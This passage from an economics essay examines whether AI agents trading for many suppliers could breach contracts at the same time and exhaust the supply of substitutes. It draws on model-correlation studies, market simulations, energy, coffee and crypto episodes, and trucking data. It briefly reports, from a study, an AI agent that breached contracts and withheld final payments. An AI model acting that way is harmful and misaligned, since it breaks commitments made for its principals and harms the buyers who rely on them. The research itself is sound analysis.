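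Another experiment by Kim and colleagues is closer to breach, because many firms each decide whether to deal with the same people. They simulated up to 20 employers that ranked job applicants with a language model and interviewed the top quarter. When each of 20 employers picked a model at random, around 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. With random rankings, the figure would be about 0.3 percent. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so shared error does not explain the whole gap. But if one supplier's agent judges a buyer's contract unprofitable, all the other suppliers' agents may likewise judge it unprofitable.

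Agents deciding whether to breach also need to estimate the damages they would owe. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. If suppliers' agents underestimate damages in the same way, they will all breach too readily, and an agent that checks its estimate with several other models may get the same wrong answer.

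A seller's duty to perform can also depend on whether an event named in the contract, such as a port closure, has happened. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports on a comparable task, in which three models judged how bets on real events had turned out. Their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher correlation in forecasts. When OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so every model's error contains the same outcome. Even unrelated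 guesses would have almost perfectly correlated errors by this measure if they were all close to 50 percent. The human range also comes from other research, which may have measured errors differently. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

Ross and colleagues avoid this difficulty by removing each model's response to the true value before comparing what is left. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and found that the more capable two models were, the more similar their remaining behaviour was. Averaging decisions across any number of models would have removed only about half of the variance in this remaining behaviour. Sharing a provider made no significant difference to how similar two models were, but with only 21 pairs of models, the test could easily have missed a modest effect like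 the one Kim and colleagues found. They also averaged five answers per scenario, which removes much of the randomness that would make two agents differ if each decided only once.

These studies concentrate on mistakes, but agents can also breach together without making any. If the price data are public and breach is clearly profitable, every competent agent will reach that conclusion, even if their developers built them differently. Human sellers decide differently partly because they make different mistakes, so models that are right more often may make simultaneous breach more likely.

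### What happens in simulated markets

Ross and colleagues then tested whether acting alike does any damage. They set up a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The traders bought and sold at random, and in each run some or all of them were replaced with agents running a single model. The agents received a signal of the true value, and the more agents there were, the more closely the price followed it. When the agents also read a mixture of unremarkable market comments, every order they placed pushed the price in the right direction.

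The researchers then gave all the agents the same misleading comments, claiming that the signal was 25 to 30 percent too high. When agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the error in a market of random traders. Between 42 and 68 percent of orders now went in the right direction, depending on the model. The errors came from the shared comments, and since every model tested was vulnerable to them, buying from a different provider would have given little protection.

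Accurate shared information helped in this market because joint buying moved the price to its correct level, but it may not help when agents breach contracts. If costs really have risen and 100 agents are all correct that breach is profitable, 100 buyers still need replacement goods in the same week.

A decision rule that responds to prices can also amplify the price changes that trigger it. Wang and Saxena (2026) found in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that 400 simulated agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent.

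*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) describes the simulation closest to a market of suppliers. Five firms, apparently all running the same model, sold one product to 50 consumers for 365 simulated days. Every day, each firm set its price, bought stock at $1 a unit and paid $2 in overheads. Consumers compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. A firm that ran out of cash left the market for good.

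With Gemini 3 Flash, 87 percent of the firms went bankrupt, and with GPT-5.4, 67 percent did. The firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and the survivors then charged more than three times cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firm failed, and prices settled at about twice cost. Only the model differed, so the choice of model largely decided whether the suppliers survived. If a whole industry used Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.4, it could therefore lose most of its firms.

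This result is less robust than it looks from the percentages. Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times, so 87 percent means 13 firms out of 15. Claude Sonnet's success also depended on how many prices consumers compared. When they compared all five, more than 65 percent of firms failed whichever model they used, even if all five were instructed to keep prices above cost. The firms had no delivery contracts to breach, although a bankrupt supplier would not deliver. And because the experiment never put different models in the same market, it cannot show whether firms failed because their agents were alike or because they priced badly.

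Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, compared single-model markets with mixed ones. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, and their average forecast determined the actual price, so optimism could drive it up. The asset was worth 60. The researchers tested 15 models, each in its own markets, and 14 of them produced the same kind of result every time. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini always created a price bubble, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. The exception, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, created a bubble in 40 percent of runs.

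Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Only two of the six had created bubbles when trading among themselves, but bubbles formed in about half of the 50 runs of the mixed market. In a further test that suggests why, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini each traded with five agents that followed price trends. Both models gave up forecasting the asset's true value and began to follow the trend too. Agents that start out different can thus become more alike by watching the same prices. Suppliers' agents might do the same if they saw competitors abandoning contracts, though nobody seems to have tested this.

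### What keeps decisions apart

Two sellers that use the same model still run different businesses. One may have bought its materials before the price rose, and the other may have a contract with a higher liability cap. Their owners may give them different instructions or access to private information about a customer. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. In Vasicek's formula, these differences increase the weight of *Z* and lower *ρ*.

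Randomness is the easiest of these to test, because developers control it with a setting called temperature. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answer two-choice questions based on common misconceptions. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation between the copies' errors from 0.85 to 0.54 and hardly affected accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70 to 62 percent.

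Randomness helps, but perhaps least when many agents are likely to breach at once. It can lead agents to different decisions when breach and performance are about equally attractive. When a price shock makes breach much the better choice, nearly every random draw will favor breach. In the single-model markets that Saxena and colleagues ran at a temperature of 1.0, the agents' forecasts differed in almost every market, but the markets nearly always ended the same way.

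Begin and colleagues also tried giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, which reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Using different models had a larger effect. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from four families. To show what this means for a group, the researchers used a standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that *n* correlated ones are worth:

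*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

Ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents from different families to about 2.2. However many agents there are, this number cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors, so adding more copies makes almost no difference. Markets of 5 to 40 agents were all about as accurate as a single agent.

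Part of the similarity appears to come from training. Developers commonly adjust a model towards answers that people, or another model, have preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the model Tülu 3 before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. These figures are a poor guide to how current agents would handle a supply contract, because the models tested are old and mostly small, and questions designed around misconceptions may produce shared errors.

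*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) put 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running the same model, in an auction where either side could propose a price. Each trader had a private price limit, from $0.75 to $3.25. An efficient market would have made six trades a round at $2. Depending on the model and the round, the agents achieved between 36 and 91 percent of the possible gains from trade. GPT-5.4 did worst, averaging between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round, because its agents kept improving their offers by a cent and rarely accepted anyone else's.

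The private limits kept these agents from all doing the same thing at once, but the agents still shared a habit that was enough to make the market work badly. Similarly, if a model tends to give up on difficult contracts too early, differences in costs may spread its agents' breaches over several weeks without reducing their number.

Instructions can probably make agents' behavior differ more than randomness does. In the supply-contract experiment described earlier, adding a sentence or changing the job description changed how often an agent breached, so sellers with different prompts could respond very differently to a price jump. But sellers in one industry have similar tasks, and many may keep the default instructions that come with a software package, so their prompts would do little to make them behave differently.

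The effect of different costs and contract terms on whether agents breach together remains untested. In the supply-contract experiment, harder contracts did not bring more breaches, so differences in cost may do less to make agents act differently than the theory assumes. However, each agent in that experiment had its own contract and random prices. A direct test would give many copies of one model different costs and terms, expose them all to the same price jump, and compare the number of breaches with the number among people or a mixture of models.

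## How many breaches at once can exhaust the supply of substitutes

If 100 suppliers' agents abandon their contracts in the same week, 100 buyers look for replacements in the cover market, which is usually the spot market for the goods. Whether they find any depends largely on where the undelivered goods go.

### Where the undelivered goods go

Suppose each seller has the goods in a warehouse and breaches because another buyer in the same market will pay more. Each breach sends the original buyer back into the market, but the buyer who gets the goods stops looking. Even a thousand such breaches therefore don't change how many goods there are or how many buyers need them. Any shortage existed before the breaches, which only change which buyers go without.

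The same is largely true of a seller that never had the goods and would have had to buy them. When it breaches, its customer replaces it as a buyer in the market. The American company Westinghouse had promised uranium to electricity companies at an average of $9.50 a pound. By 1976 the spot price was $40. *Uranium Industry 1976 and Its Problems* recounts Westinghouse's argument that buying at such prices to fill the contracts made no commercial sense. Its refusal used up no uranium, and the electricity companies now had to bid for what Westinghouse would otherwise have bought for them.

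British households went through something similar when wholesale energy prices soared. The National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market* (2022) counts 29 suppliers that failed after July 2021, with 2.4 million customers to be moved to new suppliers at an estimated cost of £2.7 billion. Nobody's heating went off, because the gas and electricity still existed and the regulator had a scheme for assigning customers to surviving suppliers. According to the BBC's *Ofgem blamed as supplier failures lead to higher energy bills*, the customers typically paid £30 a month more for the rest of their original contracts. These suppliers went bust rather than choosing to breach, but their customers had the same problem, which was a higher price rather than a lack of supply.

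The accounting fits on one line:

*buyers left short = breaches − spare units from other suppliers − undelivered units that return to the market*

If the result is negative, there is no shortage. The last term includes the goods that sellers resell and those that sellers without stock leave for others to buy. A shortage becomes likely when that term is small, which happens when the goods are never made, leave the market, stay in storage or come back too late.

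### How goods drop out of the market

A seller whose costs have risen above the contract price may stop producing, leaving it with nothing to resell. The sulphuric acid market in 2026 shows what buyers face when output stops, although the cause there was war. Chilean mines use the acid to extract copper, and the Middle East produces about a third of the sulphur used to make the acid. Mondaq's *When Supply Chains Break* cites a projection that closing the Strait of Hormuz would remove 1 to 1.5 million tonnes of sulphur from supply in the first month and could remove more than 4 million in three months. The spot price of acid in Chile doubled from $190 to $380 a tonne between 25 February and 15 April.

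Part of that rise came instead from a cut in Chinese exports. China, which makes over 40 percent of the world's sulphuric acid, told its producers to halt exports from 1 May. Its shipments to Chile had already fallen from about 151,000 tonnes in March 2025 to none in March 2026. Chilean buyers could no longer bid for this acid, even though it still existed.

Private sellers can also put goods out of a buyer's reach by selling them to richer customers. Pakistan had long-term contracts for liquefied natural gas (LNG) with the trading firm Gunvor and the Italian energy company Eni. When both cancelled cargoes due in November 2021, the contract price was about $10 per million British thermal units and the spot price was just above $30. The penalty for a missed cargo was about 30 percent of the contract price, or roughly $3, according to *Pakistan LNG issues emergency LNG tender after term cargoes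 cancelled* (Jaganathan, 2021). A supplier free to resell the gas would therefore have gained far more than it owed.

That motive is disputed. A source told Jaganathan that Gunvor had cited trouble at a plant in Equatorial Guinea and that Eni's own supplier had defaulted. SourceMaterial's *Eni chased ‘profits at any cost’ to fuel Pakistan energy crisis* (2023) estimates that Eni made half a billion dollars by selling the gas elsewhere. In a statement carried by Hart Energy, Eni denied benefiting from the missed deliveries.

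Pakistan found it harder each month to buy substitute cargoes. S&P Global's *Gunvor backs out of LNG deliveries to Pakistan for April-June deliveries* (2022) reports that it sought two cargoes for early March 2022, got no bids for one and bought the other at $25.12. The lowest offers for April and May were $34.68 and $33.53. For July, according to Dawn's *Govt opts for loadshedding over expensive LNG*, Pakistan sought four cargoes and received one offer, at $39.80, but chose power cuts because it could not afford the price. LNG Prime's *No bids in Pakistan LNG’s tender for ten spot cargoes* reports that a tender for ten cargoes between July and September drew no bids.

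LNG was scarce because European buyers were replacing Russian gas and outbidding everyone else. Two suppliers' cancellations cannot have exhausted the world's supply, so Pakistan's experience is better evidence of what victims face when a breach coincides with a shortage than evidence that breaches can cause one.

Hoarding can make a shortage worse even when no goods leave the country. Vietnam grows about a third of the world's robusta, the bean used in most instant coffee. After two poor harvests, the price rose to a 28-year high, and farmers who had sold their crop in advance held on to it. One farmer told Reuters that he released beans only to buyers who matched his new price (*Vietnam coffee farmers seek to renegotiate deals after global price surge*, 2024). A European trader had received 20 percent of the Vietnamese coffee due to him in November and December, and even paying the spot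 price might not have got him as much as he wanted.

Bloomberg's *Pricey Coffee Is Here to Stay as Hoarding, Heat Hit Vietnam Supply* put the undelivered beans at 150,000 to 200,000 tons, or 10 to 13 percent of the harvest, based on estimates from seven traders. Some farmers had income from fruit, so they could wait to sell. These farmers and the middlemen expected the price to rise from about 130,000 to as much as 150,000 dong a kilogram, and holding back beans helped push it up. Agents that share a forecast of rising prices would have the same reason to hold back goods at the same time.

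Of the cases here, Vietnam comes closest to many sellers breaking contracts because the price has moved. Other evidence suggests that such defaults are often deliberate. *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market* studies loans to coffee mills backed by advance sales to foreign buyers, and compares the spot price at delivery with the price expected in the futures market at signing. Unexpected price rises led to more defaults on fixed-price contracts but not on contracts whose price followed the market. Roughly half of the defaults were strategic, meaning the mill could have delivered.

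Yet with about a tenth of one country's crop missing, buyers could still find substitute coffee, though it was slow and expensive to obtain. Vietnam exported more than 956,000 tons in the six months to March 2024, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Nong nghiep Moi truong. Nestlé bought more beans from Brazil, Indonesia and India, and some Vietnamese exporters supplied their foreign customers at a loss.

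Hoarders may also want the goods for themselves. During the oil shortage of 2026, Baird Maritime's *West African crude stays home as sellers wait for higher bids* described sellers keeping barrels for their own refineries unless they received a particularly high bid.

Finally, a substitute may exist but be weeks away by sea. The Italian utility Edison lost deliveries in 2026 when QatarEnergy declared force majeure, a contract term that excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from performing. Geo News' *QatarEnergy extends force majeure until mid-August, says Italy's Edison* (2026) reported that by May Edison had replaced nine of 17 lost cargoes, mainly with American gas, and that its first-quarter operating profit had halved. By late October it had replaced 27 of 38, according to LNG Industry's *Lessons from LNG disputes*. The replacements made up 71 percent of the lost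 cargoes but only about 54 percent of the lost volume (2.7 of 5 billion cubic metres). Edison still met its commitments to its own customers.

### One hundred sellers and 20 spare units

In a hypothetical market where substitutes can run out, 100 sellers have each agreed to deliver one unit at $10 to a buyer who values it at $20. A shock then raises the sellers' cost to $16 per unit. Outside suppliers unaffected by the shock have 20 spare units for sale at $13, so the quoted spot price is $13.

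A seller's agent breaches because performing would lose the seller $6, while the agent expects damages of only $3 (the $13 substitute price less the $10 contract price). If only five sellers breach, their buyers purchase five of the spare units at $13, and the agents' estimate of damages is correct.

If all 100 breach, 100 buyers compete for 20 units. None of the sellers has made anything, so no goods return to the market. Buyers who would otherwise go without offer $14, then $15, and keep outbidding each other until the price reaches $20, when they no longer care whether they win. Twenty buyers get a unit at $20, and the other 80 get nothing.

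| Breaches | Units available | Buyers left with nothing | Price of a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0 | $13 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | $13 |
| 21 | 20 | 1 | $20 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | $20 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | $20 |

Each of the first 20 breaches leaves the price unchanged, so an agent watching the price gets no warning that substitutes are running out. In real markets, the price usually climbs in stages rather than all at once, as it did in Pakistan's tenders, because suppliers sell their cheapest units first and buyers differ in what they can pay.

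The result depends heavily on the assumption that the sellers who breached can't resume production in time, because they have cancelled their materials and the buyers need the goods now. If they could restart at once, they would profit from making the goods once the price passed $16, so the price would settle at about $16 and no buyer would go without. A buyer could also offer its own seller $17 to go ahead, much as the Vietnamese farmers were demanding. The assumption is plausible for a chemical or a machine part with a lead time of months, but much less plausible for a service that a seller can switch back on in an hour.

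How often breaches exceed the 20 spare units depends on how alike the sellers are. Suppose each of the 100 sellers has a 5 percent chance of breaching. Under Vasicek's formula from the previous section, more than 20 breach in about 0.4 percent of events if the correlation between sellers is 0.1, and in about 7 percent if it is 0.5. A market with enough spare supply for independent sellers could therefore run short much more often if their agents make similar decisions.

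The $13 quote is accurate for the next unit but not for the next hundred. In the oil market of 2026, the headline price was not accurate even for the next cargo. WilmerHale's *Paper Versus Physical* (2026) explains that the headline price is usually for a futures contract with delivery in a later month, while a refiner that has just lost a delivery needs a "prompt" cargo, one loading within weeks. The two prices normally move together, but in early October 2026 the price of a prompt cargo reached a record of around $154 a barrel, some $45 above the futures price. An agent that used the headline price to estimate the cost of cover would have underestimated it by nearly 30%.

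At times in April, no price would have secured a cargo straight away. Lapshin reported that on one day, eight bids for North Sea oil found no offers. But shortages like this can ease quickly. By mid-May, according to The Star's *Oil cargo prices plunge despite Gulf disruption* (2026), buyers had backed away and premiums on major North Sea grades had dropped by as much as 90 percent in a month, although the Strait of Hormuz was still closed. Traders warned that the calm might not last.

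### Why the spare units may not be for sale

In the example, the outside suppliers offer all 20 units however many buyers turn up, but real suppliers might not. Many are dealers, who buy to resell, hold small stocks and earn a thin margin on each trade. When the price is jumping, a dealer who quotes $13 may find a minute later that replacing the unit costs $18, so it is safer not to quote. If dealers hold 10 of the 20 units and stop quoting, 90 buyers go without.

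Other suppliers may hold back because they do not trust the buyer. A company that has just lost a delivery may be about to fail its own customers, and a stranger cannot easily tell whether it can pay. The supplier may demand cash in advance or sell only to firms it knows. Trust also mattered in the Vietnamese coffee trade, where Nong nghiep Moi truong reported that banks trusted only a few large exporters with the extra money needed to buy beans at the new prices. The European trader was offering to place large orders at spot prices if suppliers also delivered some of the cheap coffee they owed him, but he said this worked only with relatively reliable suppliers he knew well.

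Specialised goods may have very few makers. Qatar supplies about 30 percent of the world's helium, which chipmakers need, according to a distributor's chief executive in Evertiq's *Electronic components market* (2026). If a producer of that size stops, the others are unlikely to have enough spare capacity to replace it. If a single firm owned all 20 spare units in the example, it could charge close to $20 once it learned that the buyers had no other seller. A part made to one buyer's design may have no spot market.

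### Two automated markets that ran out of buyers

Financial markets have the best records of automated traders all needing someone to trade with at once. On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when trading was heavy. The resulting "flash crash" lasted about 36 minutes.

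*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) analysed a record of every trade in the contract. Dealers had very little room to absorb the selling. The 16 high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade many times a second, rarely held more than 4,000 contracts between them, and 179 slower market makers held about half as many. Investors who were reducing their holdings sold over 5,000 contracts in many minutes of the fall, and 10,000 to 20,000 a minute around the bottom. Buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day, according to the official report quoted in the paper.

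The price fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and the price rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. Throughout the episode, trading volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. An agent that judged the supply of substitutes by trading volume would have wrongly concluded that they were unusually plentiful.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. They worsened it by taking the last orders at each price before slower traders could. The market makers' problem seems to have been more that they were too small for the task than that they left quickly, although they did cut the time they typically held a position from about 175 seconds to 90.

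Some individual shares lost nearly all their buyers. Staff of the CFTC and SEC (2010), the American regulators of futures and securities markets, reported that bids for one share fell to nearly zero within five seconds. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes before. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains that some trades went through at a penny or at $100,000 because the only quotes left were placeholders that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. Still, more than 98 percent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 percent of their earlier price.

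No one had to break a contract for this to happen. The sellers were entitled to sell their shares, and the market was short of buyers rather than goods. Buyers could return within minutes because the shares were all still there, whereas a mine that has run out of acid cannot restart just because the price has recovered.

The crypto crash of 10 and 11 October 2025 is closer to breach, because some traders ended up owing more than they could pay. They were trading perpetual futures, which are open-ended bets on a price. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 as collateral for a $10,000 bet that a price will rise. If the price falls 9 percent, $100 of the collateral remains, and the exchange moves to close the position. If the price drops 12 percent before the exchange finds a buyer, the loss is $1,200, and someone else has to bear the extra $200.

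An insurance fund normally covers the losses of traders who fail. If many fail together and the fund runs out, the exchange reduces or closes the positions of traders on the winning side, which is called auto-deleveraging. Most exchanges start with the traders whose profit multiplied by their leverage (the size of the bet relative to the collateral) is highest.

A surprise announcement of American tariffs on Chinese goods set off the October crash. Within 24 hours, exchanges had closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) notes that several major venues, including Binance and Hyperliquid, then resorted to closing winning positions. Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $51.7 million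 more from profitable traders than it needed to cover the shortfall.

Here the same fall in prices triggered a shared rule for thousands of accounts, and exchanges had to find buyers for all those positions at once. Shared reasoning among suppliers' agents might have a similar effect. When the exchanges could not find enough buyers, traders who had met their own obligations bore the cost. A trader who held a winning position to offset losses elsewhere had to replace it in the middle of the crash, much as a buyer has to cover after a breach.

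By the end of November, the total value of open positions on Hyperliquid had fallen by nearly half. Some commentators blamed its aggressive use of auto-deleveraging, which would mean that distrust can shrink a market long after the shock. This explanation is doubtful because Binance's open positions had returned to their earlier level, even though Chitra's own figures suggest that Binance overused the procedure far more.

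The comparison with supply contracts is imperfect. The exchange closed the losing traders' positions, so those traders did not choose to stop performing. The exchanges had also published in advance the rules for closing the winners' positions, so the winners may have had no breach to complain of. The winners lost money or protection against losses, but no factory stopped for lack of a delivery. A buyer of physical goods usually has no exchange to spread the loss, so it depends on its own seller to pay.

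### When prices fall and buyers breach

When prices fall, sellers can run out of substitute buyers. Suppose 100 buyers have each agreed to pay $10 for a unit, demand collapses, and their agents all refuse delivery. If outside customers want only 20 units, at $7, the first 20 sellers can resell at that price, and the other 80 cannot find a buyer. Both financial crashes resemble this case more than the shortage, because buyers ran out. The Wyoming coal mine described earlier was also left without a buyer, after a single breach.

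By 2025 Pakistan's industry needed less gas, and the country arranged for Eni to send six cargoes elsewhere between July and December, according to Nukta's *Pakistan diverts 6 LNG shipments amid slumping demand, soaring prices*. Gas Outlook reported that in October Pakistan asked QatarEnergy to divert another 24 cargoes from its 2026 deliveries for resale abroad. Eni agreed to the diversions it made, so they were not breaches, and suppliers can usually resell one importer's surplus. But if many importers refused cargoes during a worldwide slump, suppliers would have to store the gas, sell it at a steep discount or cut production.

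## Freight and memory-chip markets in which contracts gave way to spot prices

In some industries a rise in the spot price has tempted many suppliers to abandon their contracts at the same time. The best records come from American trucking, where software logs every job a customer offers and whether the trucking company takes it. Container lines in 2021 and makers of computer memory in late 2025 faced a similar temptation, but there is less evidence of how they responded. People ran all these firms, so their behaviour gives a baseline for judging how much difference identical AI agents would make.

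### Trucking contracts that fix only the price

A company with regular freight, or shipper, usually auctions each of its routes. Trucking firms, or carriers, bid a rate that will hold for a year or two. The shipper picks a primary carrier and ranks several backups. Whenever it has a load, its software offers the job to the primary carrier first, then to the backups in order if the primary refuses. If they all refuse, the shipper turns to the spot market, where many firms post their loads on online boards.

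The contract fixes the rate but not the volume. The shipper does not promise any loads, and the carrier can refuse a load without owing anything, so a rejection is not legally a breach. But like a supplier considering breach, the carrier can choose between serving its customer at the old price and selling to someone else at the new one.

Harris and Nguyen (2023), in *Long-Term Relationships and the Spot Market*, studied the choice between the two using the records of 54 shippers and 2,020 carriers from September 2015 to August 2019. They combined these records, which cover about 1.2 million loads and 2.4 million offers, with weekly spot rates for the same routes. Across the industry, long-term relationships account for 80 percent of volume and the spot market for the rest.

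In their model, a carrier can accept a load, reject it in favour of a spot load, or reject it and leave the truck idle. For the sellers in earlier examples, breach paid when a rival bid *b* exceeded the contract price plus damages, *p* + *D*. Here *D* is zero, so other things have to keep the carrier in the contract. If spot work covers the carrier's costs, the model's rule can be written as:

*reject for a spot load when b > p + g + s + f*

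The carrier gains *g* from working with this shipper, which might come from quick loading or prompt payment. Finding a spot load costs the carrier *s*, and rejecting a contract load puts future business worth *f* at risk. Suppose the contract rate is $1.80 a mile, *g* is 10 cents, *s* is 40 cents and *f* is 10 cents (all invented figures). The carrier then keeps accepting contract loads until the spot rate passes $2.40.

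The search cost falls as the spot market gets busier. Harris and Nguyen estimate that doubling the number of spot loads on a route cuts it by about 35 cents a mile, equivalent to 29 percent of operating costs. In the example, that would lower the carrier's threshold from $2.40 to $2.05. Rejections could therefore encourage further rejections, because each rejected load that reaches the spot market adds another job for carriers to find. This would probably happen gradually, since the model ties search costs to a route's average spot volume, not its volume in any one week.

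### How many loads carriers rejected

In mid-2017 American trucking went from a surplus of trucks, which the industry calls a soft market, to a shortage, or tight market. Acocella, Caplice and Sheffi (2020), in *Elephants or goldfish?*, compared a full year of each, using a dataset of 1.9 million loads:

| | Soft market (April 2016 to April 2017) | Tight market (October 2017 to September 2018) |
|---|---|---|
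| Share of loads the primary carrier accepted | 81.9% | 68.5% |
| Average cost per load | $1,156 | $1,421 |

Primary carriers rejected about 32 percent of loads, up from about 18 percent, and the average cost of moving a load rose by 23 percent. Some of the extra rejections were not opportunistic, because trucks are more often full or in the wrong place when freight is plentiful. The shipper cannot tell whether a carrier that refused a load had no truck available. Rejections did not cause the whole increase in cost, because contract rates also rose as shippers held new auctions.

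At the peak in 2018, spot rates were well above contract rates, yet primary carriers still accepted more than two-thirds of the loads they were offered over the whole year of tight capacity. Carriers valued their customers differently, so they turned to the spot market at different spot rates. If they had all shared one cut-off, acceptance would have fallen abruptly when the spot rate passed it.

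Even a single company treated its customers differently. Harris and Nguyen separately examined one carrier, which had 143 relationships, the most in their data. In two thirds of them, the carrier began accepting fewer loads as soon as the spot rate exceeded the contract rate. In the median relationship, a rise of one standard deviation in the spot rate above the contract rate lowered the chance of acceptance by 13 percentage points, but the response varied widely. This is some evidence that differences between contracts could keep even identical agents from breaching at the same time. But a large carrier may have many dispatchers who decide differently, which weakens that evidence.

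### What kept carriers in their contracts

Shippers cannot sue a carrier for rejecting a load, but they can stop offering it loads. Harris and Nguyen (2025), in *Long-Term Relationships in the US Truckload Freight Industry*, found that this threat is the main restraint on carriers. A carrier that rejects too often loses its place at the top of the shipper's list and rarely regains it. In the paper's 2023 draft, one rejection could shorten a large carrier's expected relationship on a route, which averaged 63.5 loads, by up to five loads.

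The threat was much weaker near the end of a contract. Once carriers learned that a new auction was coming, their acceptance rate fell by 10 to 18 percentage points. A doctoral thesis, Nguyen (2023), shows that large carriers and brokers accepted fewer loads in the final weeks even if they had already won the next contract. The penalty for rejecting loads seems to have applied mostly within a single contract. In the supply-contract experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol similarly withheld last payments.

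Past generosity did not protect shippers either. In their 2020 paper, Acocella and colleagues found no sign that shippers who paid well when trucks were plentiful got better service when trucks were scarce, although many people in the industry believe they do. Carriers responded to how a shipper was treating them at the time and ignored its earlier prices and behaviour.

Acocella, Caplice and Sheffi (2024), in *Great Expectations*, used data on 318,466 loads from 68 shippers to test whether carriers are more likely to accept loads from shippers they have worked with for longer. They found a slight effect in a soft market and none in a tight one. In a tight market, carriers also became more likely to reject loads beyond a shipper's normal volume, which are the loads that most need a truck during a shortage.

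These papers all draw on records from the same freight-management company and cover only one full market cycle, so they do not independently confirm each other. Still, trucking is going through something similar in 2026. *Shippers with little choice* (Cassidy, 2026) reports that spot rates rose above contract rates in June and averaged $3.05 a mile in July, compared with $2.94 under contract. Shippers complained that carriers were demanding further increases and threatening to walk away, even from customers who had not pressed them for lower rates during the long slump before. Cassidy points out that many shippers had done so. Some who had not done so reported that their carriers kept increases small.

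In July 2026 the average contract rate was 22 percent higher than a year earlier, so many carriers were earning more without leaving their contracts. Shippers were also holding more small auctions and moving away from longer contracts. When contracts are short and easy to reprice, a price shock leads to fewer breaches, but customers still pay more.

Shippers may also have knowingly accepted the carrier's freedom to reject loads in return for a lower price, which is how Craswell defended expectation damages. This defence works only if the agreed price reflects how often the carrier will cancel. If a shipper's carriers switch to identical agents, cancellations might be no more frequent on average but all come in the same week, which the old rates would not reflect.

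### Where the rejected loads and the trucks went

If 100 carriers each reject a contract load to take spot work, the spot market gains 100 loads and 100 trucks. Harris and Nguyen model both loads and trucks spilling over from contracts, with the spot rate rising or falling until they balance. In the previous section's terms, nearly all the "undelivered units" return to the market, so trucking counts against the idea that mass breach makes substitutes vanish. Shippers struggled in 2018 because the country had more freight than trucks, and the shortage would have been the same if every carrier had kept its contract.

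Most shippers found another truck when their primary carrier turned down a load. In Harris and Nguyen's data, excluding contracts with brokers, primary carriers took 70.3 percent of loads over the whole period, backup carriers 19.8 percent, and the spot market 8.9 percent. Acocella and colleagues cite estimates that backup carriers charged on average 9 to 12 percent more than the contract rate, and spot carriers 23 to 35 percent more. In a very tight market, the spot rate can reach double the contract rate. These records follow a load until a carrier accepts it, so they may miss shipments that a company gave up on.

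Brokers helped fill the gap. A broker owns no trucks but accepts loads from shippers and hires small carriers to move them, so it can draw on many fleets. In the 2024 study by Acocella and colleagues, the odds that a broker would accept a load were about 3.6 times those for a carrier with its own trucks, all else equal. But a broker that has promised a fixed rate loses money when trucks cost more than that. Harris and Nguyen found that brokers' acceptance fell more sharply than other carriers' when spot rates rose, so this source of cover weakens as the shortage gets worse.

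A truck that leaves its contract also may not be available to the customer it left. The carrier may send it to a better-paid route in another state, or leave it idle because neither that route nor the contracted one covers its costs. The spot market on any one route is often small. On half of the routes in Harris and Nguyen's data, shippers posted fewer than 20 spot loads a week on the main online board. A single factory that needs trucks for 20 rejected loads could double the demand on such a route.

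Spot markets on individual routes are thin partly because most freight moves under contract, so Harris and Nguyen asked what would happen if all of it moved to one central spot market. Search costs would fall sharply, but the industry would still lose 38 cents a mile in a soft market and 39 cents in a tight one. These losses equal 31 and 22 percent of the median operating cost, respectively, or about 25 percent overall. The loss arises because shippers and carriers both value a load more within a relationship than at spot. Harris and Nguyen put the average premium at 58 percent for the shipper and 10 percent for the carrier.

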